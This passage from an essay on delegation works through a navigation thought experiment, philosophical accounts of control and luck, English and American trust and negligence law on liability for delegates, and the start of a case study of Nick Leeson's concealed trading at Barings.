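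The example helps Helen less than it seems to. Van de Poel and Sand require the responsible person to be able to ensure the result "under normal circumstances", and the storm and terrorist attack in their examples are abnormal circumstances. Peter's error today might also have had an abnormal cause, such as a dredger dumping silt in the channel an hour ago. But he might instead have misread a tide table on a calm morning, in which case the process failed under normal circumstances. We could class the misreading as abnormal too, but if every failure shows that the circumstances were abnormal, then any process ensures its result under normal circumstances.

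### Having control and exercising it

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and an honest lottery player doesn't control whether she wins, because she cannot win reliably. Chin and colleagues let the context and the goal-setter determine what counts as reliable (engineers, for example, may aim for equipment that works 95 per cent of the time), but they add that the reliability must not come from chance alone.

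By this definition, Helen is in control with Peter, provided that 95 per cent is reliable enough. A single failure does not cancel an ability, just as a single outage does not mean that equipment has missed its 95 per cent availability target. With Victor, Helen is not in control even when the ship arrives safely. The definition therefore supports both halves of the thesis as a claim about control. But it also makes control depend on how much reliability is required. If the ship carries crude oil, five groundings in 100 voyages are far too many, and by a standard of 99 per cent Helen lacks control with either navigator.

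The philosopher Joshua Shepherd has a definition that is less favourable to the thesis. Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, revises it slightly so that it can apply to machines as well as people. On this account, an agent exercises control in pursuit of a goal, to a given degree, if and only if three conditions hold:

- her behaviour matches the goal to at least that degree;
- her behaviour is within her normal range, which depends on how she behaves across a large and well-selected set of circumstances that includes the present ones;
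- the causal pathway that produces her behaviour is one of those normally responsible for her successes at that level.

If we treat Helen and her navigator as a single agent whose goal is to bring the ship into port, then with Peter navigating, Helen has not exercised control over the arrival today. The ship is on a sandbank, so the behaviour does not match the goal. This does not contradict Chin and colleagues, because they define an ability, while Shepherd's conditions are for exercising control on a particular occasion. A pianist who plays a passage well nearly every night is still able to play it on a night when she fumbles it. Peter's error is therefore no objection to the thesis if it means that a proper delegation gives the delegator the ability to get what she wants, but the thesis is false if it means that she exercises that ability every time.

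Victor's behaviour matches the goal, so one of the other two conditions has to exclude him. The condition on causal pathways doesn't, because all of his successes come from tossing a coin. The remaining condition is the normal range, and Victor satisfies it if something that happens half the time is normal for him, since half of his voyages end in port. The conditions would more clearly exclude a navigator who chose at random among twenty channels. Excluding Victor requires deciding that success on half of all voyages is not enough, and the definition does not set the threshold.

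Gentry's own theory gives a better reason for excluding the coin. He argues that control can extend from a person to a device. When a photographer switches on a camera's autofocus, the autofocus moves the lenses, so she controls the lenses by controlling the autofocus. Gentry requires that the device process information about the thing it controls, that the person expect suitable outputs from it, and that she delegate the subtask by bringing the device in. The coin doesn't meet the first requirement, because it processes no information about the sand and would land the same way if the channels changed places.

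A navigator can also ignore the sand without choosing at random. Suppose the north channel happens to be the deep one on 95 of 100 voyages, and Agnes always chooses north without looking at the soundings. She is right as often as Peter. But Chin and colleagues hold that control requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and Agnes senses nothing. Helen still seems to have a reliable way of reaching port, but only while the sand stays where it usually is. If it moves, Agnes will go on choosing north.

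Helen's choice of navigator makes a difference, but that alone may not give her control. Van de Poel and Sand take their account of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who distinguish two ways of describing a consequence. "Victor's guess brought the ship into port" includes how the result came about, while "the ship got into port" gives only the result. For an agent to control a consequence described in the second way, Fischer and Ravizza require that she act from a mechanism of her own that responds to reasons, and that the result respond to what she does.

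Helen seems to meet both requirements when she sails with Victor. She picked him for a reason, say because he is cheaper, and her choice made a difference, since the ship would have run aground with Peter. But she didn't know which navigator would lead to which result, so she could not have used her choice to get the ship into port. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions are for blame after the event. For responsibility beforehand, van de Poel and Sand add that the person must know of a feasible process that leads to the result and be able to monitor it and intervene. A captain who doesn't know how her navigator chooses a route cannot meet that condition.

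### A climber, a glass and a saboteur

A result isn't intentional just because the people involved meant it to happen. Victor also means to reach port, and Helen means him to, as she could even if she knew about the coin. The philosopher Carlos Núñez argues that people can intend what others will do while believing that they cannot control it. He observes that he can invite his friends and try to persuade them to come, but they may have better things to do. A person can therefore intend a result, and get it, without having any control over it.

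Philosophers call a causal chain deviant when an intention or desire leads to the result by the wrong route. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard example. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he realises that he could be if he loosened his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire for the other man to fall caused the fall, yet he did not drop him intentionally. In an article on action, Di Nucci notes that Davidson himself admitted that such chains would be a problem for any attempt to give sufficient conditions for acting intentionally.

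*Practical Knowledge without Luminosity* discusses a milder example, from Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele. A philosopher intends to knock over his glass to distract his commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes, hits the glass and knocks it to the floor. The paper's explanation is that his hand was not under his control when it hit the glass. This is useful to the thesis because it identifies what is missing as control rather than a further intention.

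Delegation adds steps between an intention and its result, so more can go wrong. Suppose Helen appoints Gregor as navigator, but he wants to wreck the ship for a share of the insurance money. He mixes up the two channels on the chart, sends the ship into the one he believes is shallow, and brings it safely into port. Helen appointed Gregor because she intended the ship to arrive, and his instructions led to its arrival, but nobody would say that she controlled the outcome.

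According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson also held that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description". Gregor intentionally sent the ship into the north channel. In doing so he also sent it into port, but not intentionally. Helen had described the task as "bring us into port", and Gregor was trying to do the opposite.

Suppose next that Gregor always holds his chart upside down, so his attempts at sabotage bring the ship into port on 95 of 100 voyages. Gregor is now as reliable as Peter. If Helen knows about the chart, she can use him as a sailor might use a compass that always points south. If she doesn't, she depends on a mistake that could end as soon as he turns the chart round. She would not know what to check, and if she explained the chart to him, he would use it to wreck her ship.

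So a delegate's good intentions are not necessary for control. Di Nucci holds that people can delegate control even to a bicycle lock, which has no intentions. To this extent it is misleading to call delegation an intentional concept. The delegator needs an aim and enough understanding of the delegate to rely on him and correct him, but the delegate does not have to share her aim. Good intentions matter mostly because they make people easier to rely on. Peter will try to reach port even in a harbour he has never seen, and Helen could not rely on Gregor to do that.

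Victor differs from the climber and Gregor because everything goes as he plans. He means to toss a coin and follow the result, and he does. *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity* has a separate class for people who carry out an intention in the ordinary way but succeed only by luck. To fix the problem, Helen would have to replace Victor's method, because carrying it out more carefully would not help.

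### Hitting the target because of skill

The epistemologist Ernest Sosa developed a vocabulary for this kind of case. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt, as when a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and it hits the target only because a second gust blows it back.

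| | Accurate | Adroit | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter on an ordinary day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peter today | No | Yes | No |
| Victor today | Yes | No | No |

The table is about navigators, but the thesis is about what captains do. J. Adam Carter helps to connect the two by extending Sosa's scheme to trust. On his account, trusting somebody with something is itself a performance, which aims at that person taking care of it as entrusted. One can therefore ask whether Helen's trust succeeded, whether it was competent, and whether it succeeded because it was competent. If she chose Peter for his record, her trust in him today is competent but unsuccessful. If she drew his name out of a hat and he brought the ship in on an ordinary day, his navigation was apt but her trust was not. Under Norman and Reed's rule, one could not make this distinction in the case of the careless request to a thorough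 intern.

In these terms, the full thesis says that a successful delegation is an adroit one. An apt delegation requires more than proper delegation and the right result, because the result must also come from the delegation. Suppose Helen chooses Peter with care, Peter falls ill, and he quietly asks Victor to take his place. Victor tosses his coin and the ship reaches port. Helen delegated properly and got the right result, but her care had nothing to do with the ship's arrival. Anyone who thinks success requires both proper delegation and the right result should also require this connection between them.

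Sosa's scheme therefore supports the claim that luck is not enough, but it only partly supports the other half of the thesis. A skilled archer who misses may have shot well, but she has still missed. Likewise, Helen can have delegated well today without achieving everything her delegation was for. Carter's version makes this difficulty for the thesis worse, because it gives trust an aim beyond the person who trusts, and today's trust in Peter does not achieve that aim.

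### Does reliability bring the outcome back?

The thesis contrasts control with outcomes, but nearly every account of control that supports it appeals to reliability, which is a matter of outcomes. Peter gives Helen control because 95 of 100 voyages with him would end in port. If most of them ended on a sandbank, diligence with the tide tables would not give her control. So it looks as if delegation is an extensional concept after all, and the only mistake is to judge it by one result instead of many.

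This objection is largely right, but the outcomes that matter for control are those that would occur across a range of possible voyages. Actual results are only evidence about that range. If Peter retired after today, his record with this captain would be one voyage and one grounding, but it would still be true that he would have succeeded on 95 of 100 similar voyages. Victor could be right ten times in a row and still be guessing, since this happens by chance once in 1,024 series of ten. Even Peter has only about a 60 per cent chance of making ten correct choices in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

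How much a single result shows depends on what Helen knows already. Suppose she has a new navigator who is equally likely, as far as she can tell, to be as good as Peter or to be tossing a coin. After one safe arrival, the probability that he is as good as Peter rises from 50 per cent to about 66. After one grounding, it falls to about 9:

$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{grounding}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.09$$

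A bad result is therefore a good reason to doubt a navigator she knows nothing about, but a poor reason to doubt Peter if he has already been right on 95 of 100 voyages. The grounding divides the odds that the navigator isn't guessing by ten in both cases, but Peter's record makes guessing so improbable that a tenfold change hardly matters.

Agnes poses a different problem, because she and Peter would both be right on 95 of 100 voyages. If control depended only on that total, Helen would have equal control with either navigator. One response is that control also depends on the process, and Peter responds to the position of the sand while Agnes doesn't. Somebody who judges by outcomes can reply that the difference also shows up in outcomes, if one looks at more of them. Agnes is always wrong on the five voyages in 100 when the south channel is the deep one. If the sand shifted so that each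 channel was the deep one half the time, she would be right only 50 per cent of the time, while Peter would stay at 95 per cent if he reads both channels equally well.

This reply works, but only after someone has decided which voyages to count. Shepherd's definition refers to a "sufficiently large and well-selected" set of circumstances, and the outcomes themselves cannot select it. The choice matters even when the ship, the navigator and the weather are all the same. Suppose Helen draws a name from a hat that holds only Peter's and Victor's, and gets Peter's. Across voyages with Peter, she reaches port 95 per cent of the time. Across voyages on which she draws a name, she reaches port only

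$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.725$$

of the time. Both figures are correct. The higher one is the right measure of the control she has once Peter is at the chart table. The lower one is the right measure of how well she delegated, because drawing a name is what she did.

Given a description of the delegating act and the relevant circumstances, outcomes can determine how reliable the delegation is. But that description has to include what Helen knew and how she chose, which the ship's position doesn't show. The thesis is right to reject judgement by a single outcome, but it goes too far if it makes control entirely independent of outcomes.

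### What Helen still controls on the sandbank

When Peter runs the ship aground on the sand, Helen does not control whether it reaches port on this tide. The arrangements she made determine what else she controls.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can guide something without doing anything to it. In his example, a driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. He still guides the car if he is ready to intervene and able to do so effectively. By this standard, Helen guides the ship through Peter if she is on the bridge watching the depth gauge, even if she never overrules him. If she is asleep in her cabin, she is not guiding this approach, even though her navigator is reliable.

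Supervision also changes the figures. Let *r* be the share of voyages on which the navigator chooses correctly, and *c* the share of his errors that Helen catches in time. If she never overrules a correct choice, the ship reaches port on a share of voyages equal to

$$r + (1-r)\,c$$

If Helen catches half of the errors, the share rises from 95 to 97.5 per cent with Peter and from 50 to 75 per cent with Victor. She would have to catch nine out of ten of Victor's errors to be as safe with him as with an unsupervised Peter. She would then be doing most of the navigation herself, and would have lost much of what Di Nucci says people gain by delegating.

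Helen can also set limits beforehand. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control an autonomous system even if they do not oversee it while it operates, by restricting how and where it is used and by tying each use to a particular human decision. Helen might tell Peter to enter at low speed and only on a rising tide. If he then chooses wrongly, the ship settles gently on the sand and floats off a few hours later. Helen has controlled how bad a grounding could be, though not whether it happened.

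The same event can also look different to somebody with a larger goal. Chin and colleagues point out that control exists at different levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A company that sends Peter on 100 voyages can expect about five groundings. If his errors are independent, the chance that at least 90 of the voyages end in port is about 99 per cent. With Victor that chance is practically zero. The company can plan its year around Peter's record and treat today's grounding as one of the five it expected.

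Helen's only ship is on a sandbank. If she chose Peter for his record, set sensible limits and stayed on the bridge, she still controls how much damage his error does and what happens next, including whether to call a tug and whether Peter chooses the next channel. If she chose him just as carefully but set no limits and went to bed, then until somebody wakes her, she has controlled only the choice of navigator.

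## A trustee's absconding broker and a school's swimming lesson: careful delegation with bad results

Even if Helen delegated well, somebody has to pay for the tug and the damage to the ship. Courts have to decide who pays when a sensible choice of delegate ends in a loss, and English law has two opposite answers. A trustee who takes proper care in choosing a broker does not have to replace money the broker steals, but a school that takes just as much care in choosing a swimming instructor may still have to compensate a pupil the instructor negligently injures.

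### The trustee who paid his broker

A trustee must manage property in the interest of other people, the beneficiaries. In *Re Speight. Speight v Gaunt*, which the House of Lords decided in November 1883, the trustee was Isaac Gaunt, a cloth manufacturer who lived between Leeds and Bradford. The beneficiaries were the widow and children of John Speight, who had died in 1877. In February 1881 Gaunt had £15,275 of their money to invest. Speight's will allowed him to buy the securities of municipal corporations (town authorities), and he decided to divide the sum between Leeds, Huddersfield and Halifax.

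Gaunt made that decision himself and delegated only the buying. Richard Ernest Cooke, a broker in Bradford, gave him a bought-note, a document recording the purchase, supposedly subject to the rules of the London Stock Exchange. Cooke said payment was due the next day, when the exchange settled its accounts, and Gaunt paid him the whole sum. Cooke never obtained the securities. He kept the money and eventually became insolvent, so only Gaunt could replace it.

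The Speights' lawyers argued that Gaunt should not have used a broker for securities that were not on the market, and that he should not have handed over cash without seeing what he got for it. Some of the securities were in fact available only from the corporations. The lawyers also pointed out that the bought-note mentioned neither a commission nor a date for payment. They said any ordinary reader would have realised that the money was to go straight to the corporations as a loan. Gaunt's lawyers made the good point that their opponents had filed and then amended their claim without noticing this themselves.

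The first judge ruled against Gaunt, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and the House of Lords upheld the reversal, although one of its four judges, Lord FitzGerald, had doubts. Lord Selborne, the Lord Chancellor, took the standard from an eighteenth-century case, *Ex parte Belchier*. It allows a trustee to employ an agent wherever people who manage their own affairs with reasonable care would ordinarily do so, and to let money pass through the agent's hands if that is the usual course of business. If the agent then loses the money through fraud or neglect, and the trustee has done nothing else wrong, the trustee does not have to make good the loss. Prudent investors on the London exchange paid their brokers as Gaunt had, and the judges found nothing in the transaction that should have made him suspicious.

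Gaunt only had to notice what an ordinary prudent man of business would have noticed, even though there was evidence that the form of the note would have alerted some experts. The standard did not depend on Gaunt's own judgment either, so an honest but gullible trustee would presumably have failed it.

Lord Selborne also said that a trustee may delegate only where ordinary business practice makes it necessary, not "at his own mere will and pleasure", and that Gaunt had to justify the payment. He thought Gaunt could not have done so if Cooke had described the contracts as direct loans to the corporations, because there would then have been no good reason for the money to go through Cooke.

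This remark supports the second half of the thesis better than the decision alone does. In Lord Selborne's hypothetical version of the case, the same broker takes the same sum from the same family, and the only difference is what Gaunt knew when he paid. If Gaunt is liable in only one version, the loss cannot be what makes him liable.

Courts did hold trustees to this standard. In an 1887 case available on BAILII, an online archive of British and Irish judgments, the House of Lords upheld a ruling that trustees had to make up the shortfall on an insecure investment. Lord Watson agreed that the law requires no more diligence of a trustee than of an ordinary prudent man managing his own affairs, but added that a trustee has less freedom in choosing investments than someone investing his own money.

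### Choosing, instructing and reviewing

In England and Wales, the rule is now in the *Trustee Act 2000*, whose sections on liability for delegates have no outstanding amendments. The Act replaced provisions that had governed the matter since 1925, rather than simply copying *Speight v Gaunt* into statute. Its official notes call those provisions unsatisfactory and explain that replacing them would give beneficiaries more protection.

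Under section 23, in *Part IV Agents, nominees and custodians*, a trustee is not liable for what an agent does unless the trustee failed to take the required care when setting up the arrangement or reviewing it. Setting it up includes choosing the agent, settling the terms and preparing any policy statement, according to the notes on a matching section of the *Trustee Act (Northern Ireland) 2001*. Trustees must keep the arrangement under review for as long as the agent acts for them.

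In the policy statement, trustees have to give written guidance to agents who manage the trust's assets and, under section 15 of the *Trustee Act 2000*, frame it so that the agents will act in the best interests of the trust. Gaunt had little need of one, because he had already picked the three towns. A trustee who lets an agent pick the investments delegates a great deal of judgement, and so has more to explain to the agent.

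Review matters because a delegation can start well and become careless later. Gaunt's own lawyers mentioned an earlier trustee who had committed a clear breach by leaving government bills with a broker after the transaction was complete. Giving the broker the bills may not have been wrong, but he no longer had any reason to hold them.

Section 23 sets out only when a trustee is not liable, so a careless trustee is not necessarily liable for everything his agent does. Suppose a trustee hires a broker without checking her references, which are excellent, and she then commits a fraud that no reference would have revealed. The trustee has lost the protection of section 23. Whether he must repay the loss depends on whether the law requires his carelessness to have caused it, and the section does not settle that.

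American law arrived at much the same duties from a different starting point. Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, describes an older rule under which a trustee could not delegate the choice of investments. There was good reason to forbid delegating the *whole* trust, since a trustee could otherwise resign without the court's permission by calling his successor an agent. But Langbein thought it made little sense to forbid trustees to delegate investment. He compared managing a portfolio to stomach surgery and nuclear engineering, and saw no reason to expect an ordinary trustee to be good at it.

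Even under the old rule, trustees could take an expert adviser's recommendations as long as they made the final decision, and they often approved whatever the adviser recommended. When beneficiaries sued, the parties argued about whether the trustee had exercised independent judgement. Langbein thought it more useful to ask whether the trustee had taken care in selecting, instructing and monitoring the adviser.

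Those three tasks became the core of section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model state law that the Uniform Law Commission approved in 1994. Nearly all states have enacted it. Greenleaf Trust's *Trustee's Duty to Delegate* (2023) lists only Delaware, Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, New York and Pennsylvania as using their own standards. The Texas Property Code's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2003) requires a trustee to use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the agent's actions. A trustee may delegate only what a prudent trustee of comparable skills could properly delegate. In Mississippi's version, which PocketLaw reproduces, a trustee who meets these requirements is not liable for the agent's decisions or actions. The agent must also take care, and is liable to the trust for failing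 to do so.

Section 8 of the model act addresses outcomes more directly than the English statute. In the words of the Texas Property Code, compliance is judged by the facts and circumstances at the time of the trustee's decision or action "and not by hindsight". According to Wisconsin Legislature records, the state applies the same rule to people who manage estates, conservatorships and guardianships.

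Results still matter when hindsight is excluded. If a manager hired in January loses money in the spring, the trustee should consider the loss, among other facts, at the summer review. The loss does not show that hiring her was imprudent, although it may be a reason to look again at how the trustee chose her.

The ban on hindsight also supports the first half of the thesis, because it applies to good results as well as bad ones. A good result cannot justify a careless choice. Suppose a trustee gives the trust's savings to a stranger he meets at a market, and the stranger buys exactly the right securities. The trustee still chose him carelessly, but he has nothing to replace because the beneficiaries have lost nothing.

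Under trust law, whether a trustee complied with his duty in delegating depends on what he knew, or should have known, when he delegated. Luck affects only what a careless trustee has to pay. If two trustees are equally careless in entrusting savings to strangers, and only one stranger runs off with the money, only the trustee who chose that stranger has to pay.

### The school and the swimming pool

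On 5 July 2000 a class from Whitmore Junior School in Essex went to a public pool in Basildon for a swimming lesson. The lesson took place in school hours, and swimming was part of the national curriculum. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl in the class got into difficulties and suffered a serious brain injury from lack of oxygen. The council, which was the education authority, employed neither the swimming teacher nor the lifeguard. Beryl Stopford, an independent contractor whom the council paid to provide the lessons, had supplied both.

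The pupil sued, alleging among other things that the teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent and that the council was liable for this because it owed her a "non-delegable duty of care". The High Court struck out the allegation about the council's duty before any trial. The Court of Appeal agreed by a majority, but in October 2013 the Supreme Court unanimously restored it. The Supreme Court decided only that, on the limited facts before it, the council would be in breach of its duty if the teacher or the lifeguard had been negligent and the pupil had been injured as a result. It did not find that anyone at the pool had been careless or that the council had chosen Stopford well.

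"Non-delegable" is a misleading word, because the council was free to hire others to teach swimming. Lord Sumption explained in the main judgment that whoever owes such a duty can usually delegate the work, but not the duty itself. A school with an ordinary duty of care must be careful in what it does itself, including choosing a contractor, whereas one with a non-delegable duty must ensure that whoever does the work is careful.

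Lord Sumption set aside cases about hazards and public highways and gave five features of the remaining cases in which such a duty arises:

1. The person harmed is a patient, a child or somebody else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant for protection, such as a prisoner or a resident of a care home.
2. Before the negligent act, the defendant already had a relationship with that person which put them in the defendant's custody or care, and from which a court can infer a positive duty to protect them.
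3. The person harmed has no control over whether the defendant does the work personally, through employees or through somebody else.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of that positive duty, along with the custody or care and the control that go with it.
5. The delegate has been negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

The duty does not make a school liable for everyone its pupils meet on an outing. Lord Sumption's exceptions include bus drivers, zoos and museums, provided that the school has not given them control over the child. If a school's duty is only to *arrange* a service, as in an earlier case about a taxi firm that drove children to school, it is not liable for a contractor's negligence unless it was itself negligent, for example in choosing the contractor. The judges asked much the same question about Gaunt's broker.

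A non-delegable duty of care does not guarantee safety either. Lord Sumption quoted Lord Blackburn's 1883 judgment about a builder who damaged a wall shared by two houses. The owner who had hired the builder did not have to prevent all damage, but he did have to see that the people working on the wall used reasonable skill and care, and he could not escape that duty by hiring someone else.

This distinction helps with a difficulty in van de Poel and Sand's example of the transport director. They argued that she fulfils her responsibility even if a storm harms the passengers, but it was unclear whether she also does so if a well-qualified driver makes a mistake on an ordinary day. If the director had a non-delegable duty to see that the driver took care, she would breach it if the driver made a careless mistake, but not if a storm harmed the passengers.

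### Fault without a careless delegator

Employers often pay for their employees' carelessness under a different rule, vicarious liability. The employee commits the wrong, and the law holds the employer liable for it as a matter of public policy, even if the employer broke no duty of his own. Courts have extended the rule to some relationships that resemble employment, but not to truly independent contractors, such as Stopford appears to have been. The pupil therefore needed to show that the council had a duty of its own.

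Lady Hale illustrated the difference in the UK Supreme Court with three imaginary ten-year-olds, each hurt by somebody's carelessness during a school swimming lesson. Amelia goes to an expensive private school, which has a contract with her parents. Belinda's school uses swimming teachers and lifeguards employed by the local authority, which is therefore vicariously liable. Clara's state-funded school hires a contractor. Unless her school has a non-delegable duty, Clara alone cannot sue her school, although she had no more say than the others in who watched her swim.

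Strict liability goes further, because it can apply when nobody is at fault. If it applied to swimming lessons, a school would have to pay for harm from a pupil's seizure that no careful lifeguard could have noticed in time. English law has a rule of this general kind for some dangerous things that escape from a person's land. Lawyers trace it to *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century case about a reservoir. The High Court of Australia has absorbed the rule into ordinary negligence law, but English courts have not.

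The four rules differ in which part of a delegation they examine.

| Rule | Must the delegator be at fault? | Must the delegate be at fault? | What matters, once there is a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trustee's liability for an agent | Yes | Not always | The delegating act, including the review |
| Vicarious liability | No | Yes | The employee's performance |
| Non-delegable duty of care | No | Yes | The delegate's performance |
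| Strict liability | No | No | The harm and what caused it |

Only the trustee's rule depends on whether the delegator delegated well. Under the other three, a court can order payment without deciding that question, so the payment does not show that the delegation was careless. Non-delegable duties fit this description a little less easily than vicarious liability, because a school that has to pay has broken a duty of its own. But Lady Hale explained that the school need not be at fault, because its duty was to see that whoever did the work did it without fault.

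A 1937 House of Lords case that Lord Sumption quoted, on a colliery owner's duty to provide a safe system of work, makes the separation clearer. Lord Macmillan observed that an owner who lacks the technical knowledge to manage the mine *must* hand the task to somebody else, but remains responsible "no matter how competent the agent selected" may be. Since such an owner would be at fault for not delegating, it would be odd to infer from any payment he has to make that he should have run the mine himself.

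The non-delegable duty fits the first half of the thesis less well. Suppose a school picks a swimming contractor from a telephone directory without any checks, and the contractor happens to be excellent and watches every child closely. If the duty requires only that the people who do the work are careful, the school has met it, even though it chose badly and was lucky.

Lord Sumption also thought that the relevant control was the school's control over the child, which it had handed to people at the pool, rather than the kind of control that Helen wanted over her ship. Earlier judges had suggested that a defendant must control the place where the injury happens. He disagreed, and pointed out that a defendant with a non-delegable duty can be liable without any control over that place.

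### Which innocent person pays?

In both cases, somebody else ought to pay first. If Cooke had been solvent, the natural course would have been to recover the money from him, and if Stopford's staff were negligent, the pupil could claim against them. Lord Blackburn noted that a person with a non-delegable duty may get a contractor to agree to reimburse him. A school with such an agreement may therefore pay nothing, as long as the contractor can afford to reimburse it. When the person at fault cannot pay, the law has to decide which blameless person bears the loss.

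The UK Supreme Court had several reasons for placing the duty on the school. The law requires parents to entrust their child to a school, and they generally have no say in its choice of contractors and no way to judge how competent those contractors are, though the school can find out. Until fairly recently, schools mostly used their own staff for such work and were vicariously liable for them. Without a non-delegable duty, pupils would have lost protection just because schools began to outsource the work. Private schools already owed the same duty by contract.

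According to UKSC Blog, Tomlinson LJ worried in the Court of Appeal that liability could have a "chilling effect" on activities that schools cannot provide with their own staff and facilities. Lord Sumption's point about outsourcing does not fully answer this concern, because a school that never had a pool or a lifeguard has not outsourced work its own staff used to do. His limits on the duty answer more of it, since they exclude holiday trips and ordinary museum visits, but schools can still be liable for swimming lessons in school hours.

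The legal scholar Glanville Williams made the more basic objection that only the person at fault should pay. He thought that contractors were often richer than the people who hired them, and that insolvent contractors were too rare to justify such complicated rules. Lady Hale replied that large organisations may now outsource work to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Their disagreement is partly about who can afford to pay, so evidence of how carefully the school chose its contractor would not resolve it.

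A rule protecting people who did not choose the delegate would not explain both cases. Speight's widow and children had not chosen Cooke, yet they bore the loss of £15,275. Their lack of choice was a reason to hold Gaunt to a standard of care, but it was not enough to make him liable for his broker's dishonesty.

A better explanation starts from what each delegator took on. The school had undertaken to teach and supervise the child, and the lesson was part of that. Gaunt had undertaken to manage the trust's money prudently. That does not ordinarily include acting as a stockbroker, and a prudent person would have invested through one. There is also a practical reason to spare the trustee, since people like Gaunt, a cloth manufacturer, might be unwilling to serve if they had to guarantee every broker and banker they used.

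This explanation is open to challenge. A trustee is supposed to keep the money safe, and one could describe that as the task Gaunt handed to Cooke when he paid him. Lord Selborne came close to this view when he held that trustees are answerable for trust money not yet invested, unless they can justify what they did. How much a delegator undertook often depends on how broadly one describes the task, and judges have discretion in describing it.

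That discretion affects who bears the loss more than whether the delegation was careful. If Parliament made trustees repay whatever their brokers steal, later trustees in Gaunt's position would probably buy insurance. But a trustee who acted exactly as he did would have chosen his broker just as prudently.

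## Nick Leeson at Barings: apparent success under poor supervision

Isaac Gaunt chose and used his broker with proper care and lost the money anyway. By contrast, Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, poorly supervised Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, but his results looked excellent for more than two years. He was hiding losses that bankrupted the bank in February 1995. The official British account is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), published that July. When the House of Lords debated it three days later, Lord Eatwell named three causes of the collapse, including Leeson's unauthorised and concealed trading and "a total management failure at Barings" (Hansard, 1995).

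### What Barings handed over

A subsidiary, Barings Futures (Singapore), began trading on SIMEX, the Singapore futures exchange, on 1 July 1992. A futures contract commits two parties to a trade at a set price on a later date. Many of Leeson's contracts followed the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares. Brown and Steenbeek explain in *Doubling*, a study of his trading, that Barings put him in charge of both trading and settlement, the back-office work of confirming, recording and paying for trades. Banks usually separate these jobs so that the back office can catch a trader who breaks the rules. Barings thought this unnecessary because Leeson and his staff would only carry out orders that other Barings companies placed for their clients.

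By early 1993 Leeson's job had grown to include trading with the group's own money, mainly to exploit small differences between the prices of Nikkei contracts in Singapore and Osaka. He was supposed to buy in the cheaper market and sell the same amount in the more expensive one, so that a loss on one side would cancel a gain on the other whichever way the index moved. Barings called this arbitrage "switching". According to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the Board's report, Leeson was allowed to take positions only for switching or to fill clients' orders, and he was never allowed to sell options. The seller of an option receives a fee at once but may have to pay out far more if the market moves the wrong way. Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson* points out that Barings set no overall limit on how much arbitrage he could do.

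### Account 88888

On 3 July 1992, two days after trading began, Leeson opened account 88888. It was nominally an error account, which traders use to deal with small mistakes. Around 8 July he had the software changed so that the daily reports to London left it out. He used account 88888 to speculate, and to absorb losses so that the accounts reported to London would show a profit.

One of his methods was to trade between two Barings accounts and then alter the price in the Singapore books. *Not Just One Man* reproduces some examples from the Board's report. On 23 January 1995, account 88888 bought 3,000 Nikkei contracts from the switching account at 17,810, but the books gave the price as 18,815. Each index point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the false price moved about ¥1.5 billion from the hidden account to the switching account:

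$$3{,}000 \times (18{,}815 - 17{,}810) \times ¥500 \approx ¥1.5 \text{ billion}$$

Barings had only traded with itself, so it had earned nothing.

Leeson also needed cash, because exchanges require traders to deposit money, known as margin, against possible losses. He raised some by selling options and got the rest from London by giving false reasons. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a later High Court case against the group's auditors, describes how he used false entries to bring the hidden account's balance to zero at the end of most months, then reversed them the next day.

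The Board's figures, as *Not Just One Man* gives them, show how far the reported results were from the real ones.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| 1995, until the collapse | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

Three-quarters of the loss came in the last two months. Leeson had sold options that would make money if the Nikkei stayed roughly between 19,000 and 20,000. On 17 January 1995, with the index at 19,350, an earthquake struck Kobe, and by 23 January the index had fallen to 17,950. Leeson bought futures, hoping it would recover, and by 22 February account 88888 held more than 60,000 Nikkei contracts. The next day Barings could not meet its margin payments. Administrators took over on 26 February, according to the Reserve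 Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), and the Dutch group ING later bought the bank for £1.

### The warnings

In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors reported that Leeson's two roles were "an excessive concentration of powers" and that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations of the SIMEX and bank accounts. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would give up these duties "with immediate effect". According to *Not Just One Man*, Leeson kept all of them, and no senior manager in London checked.

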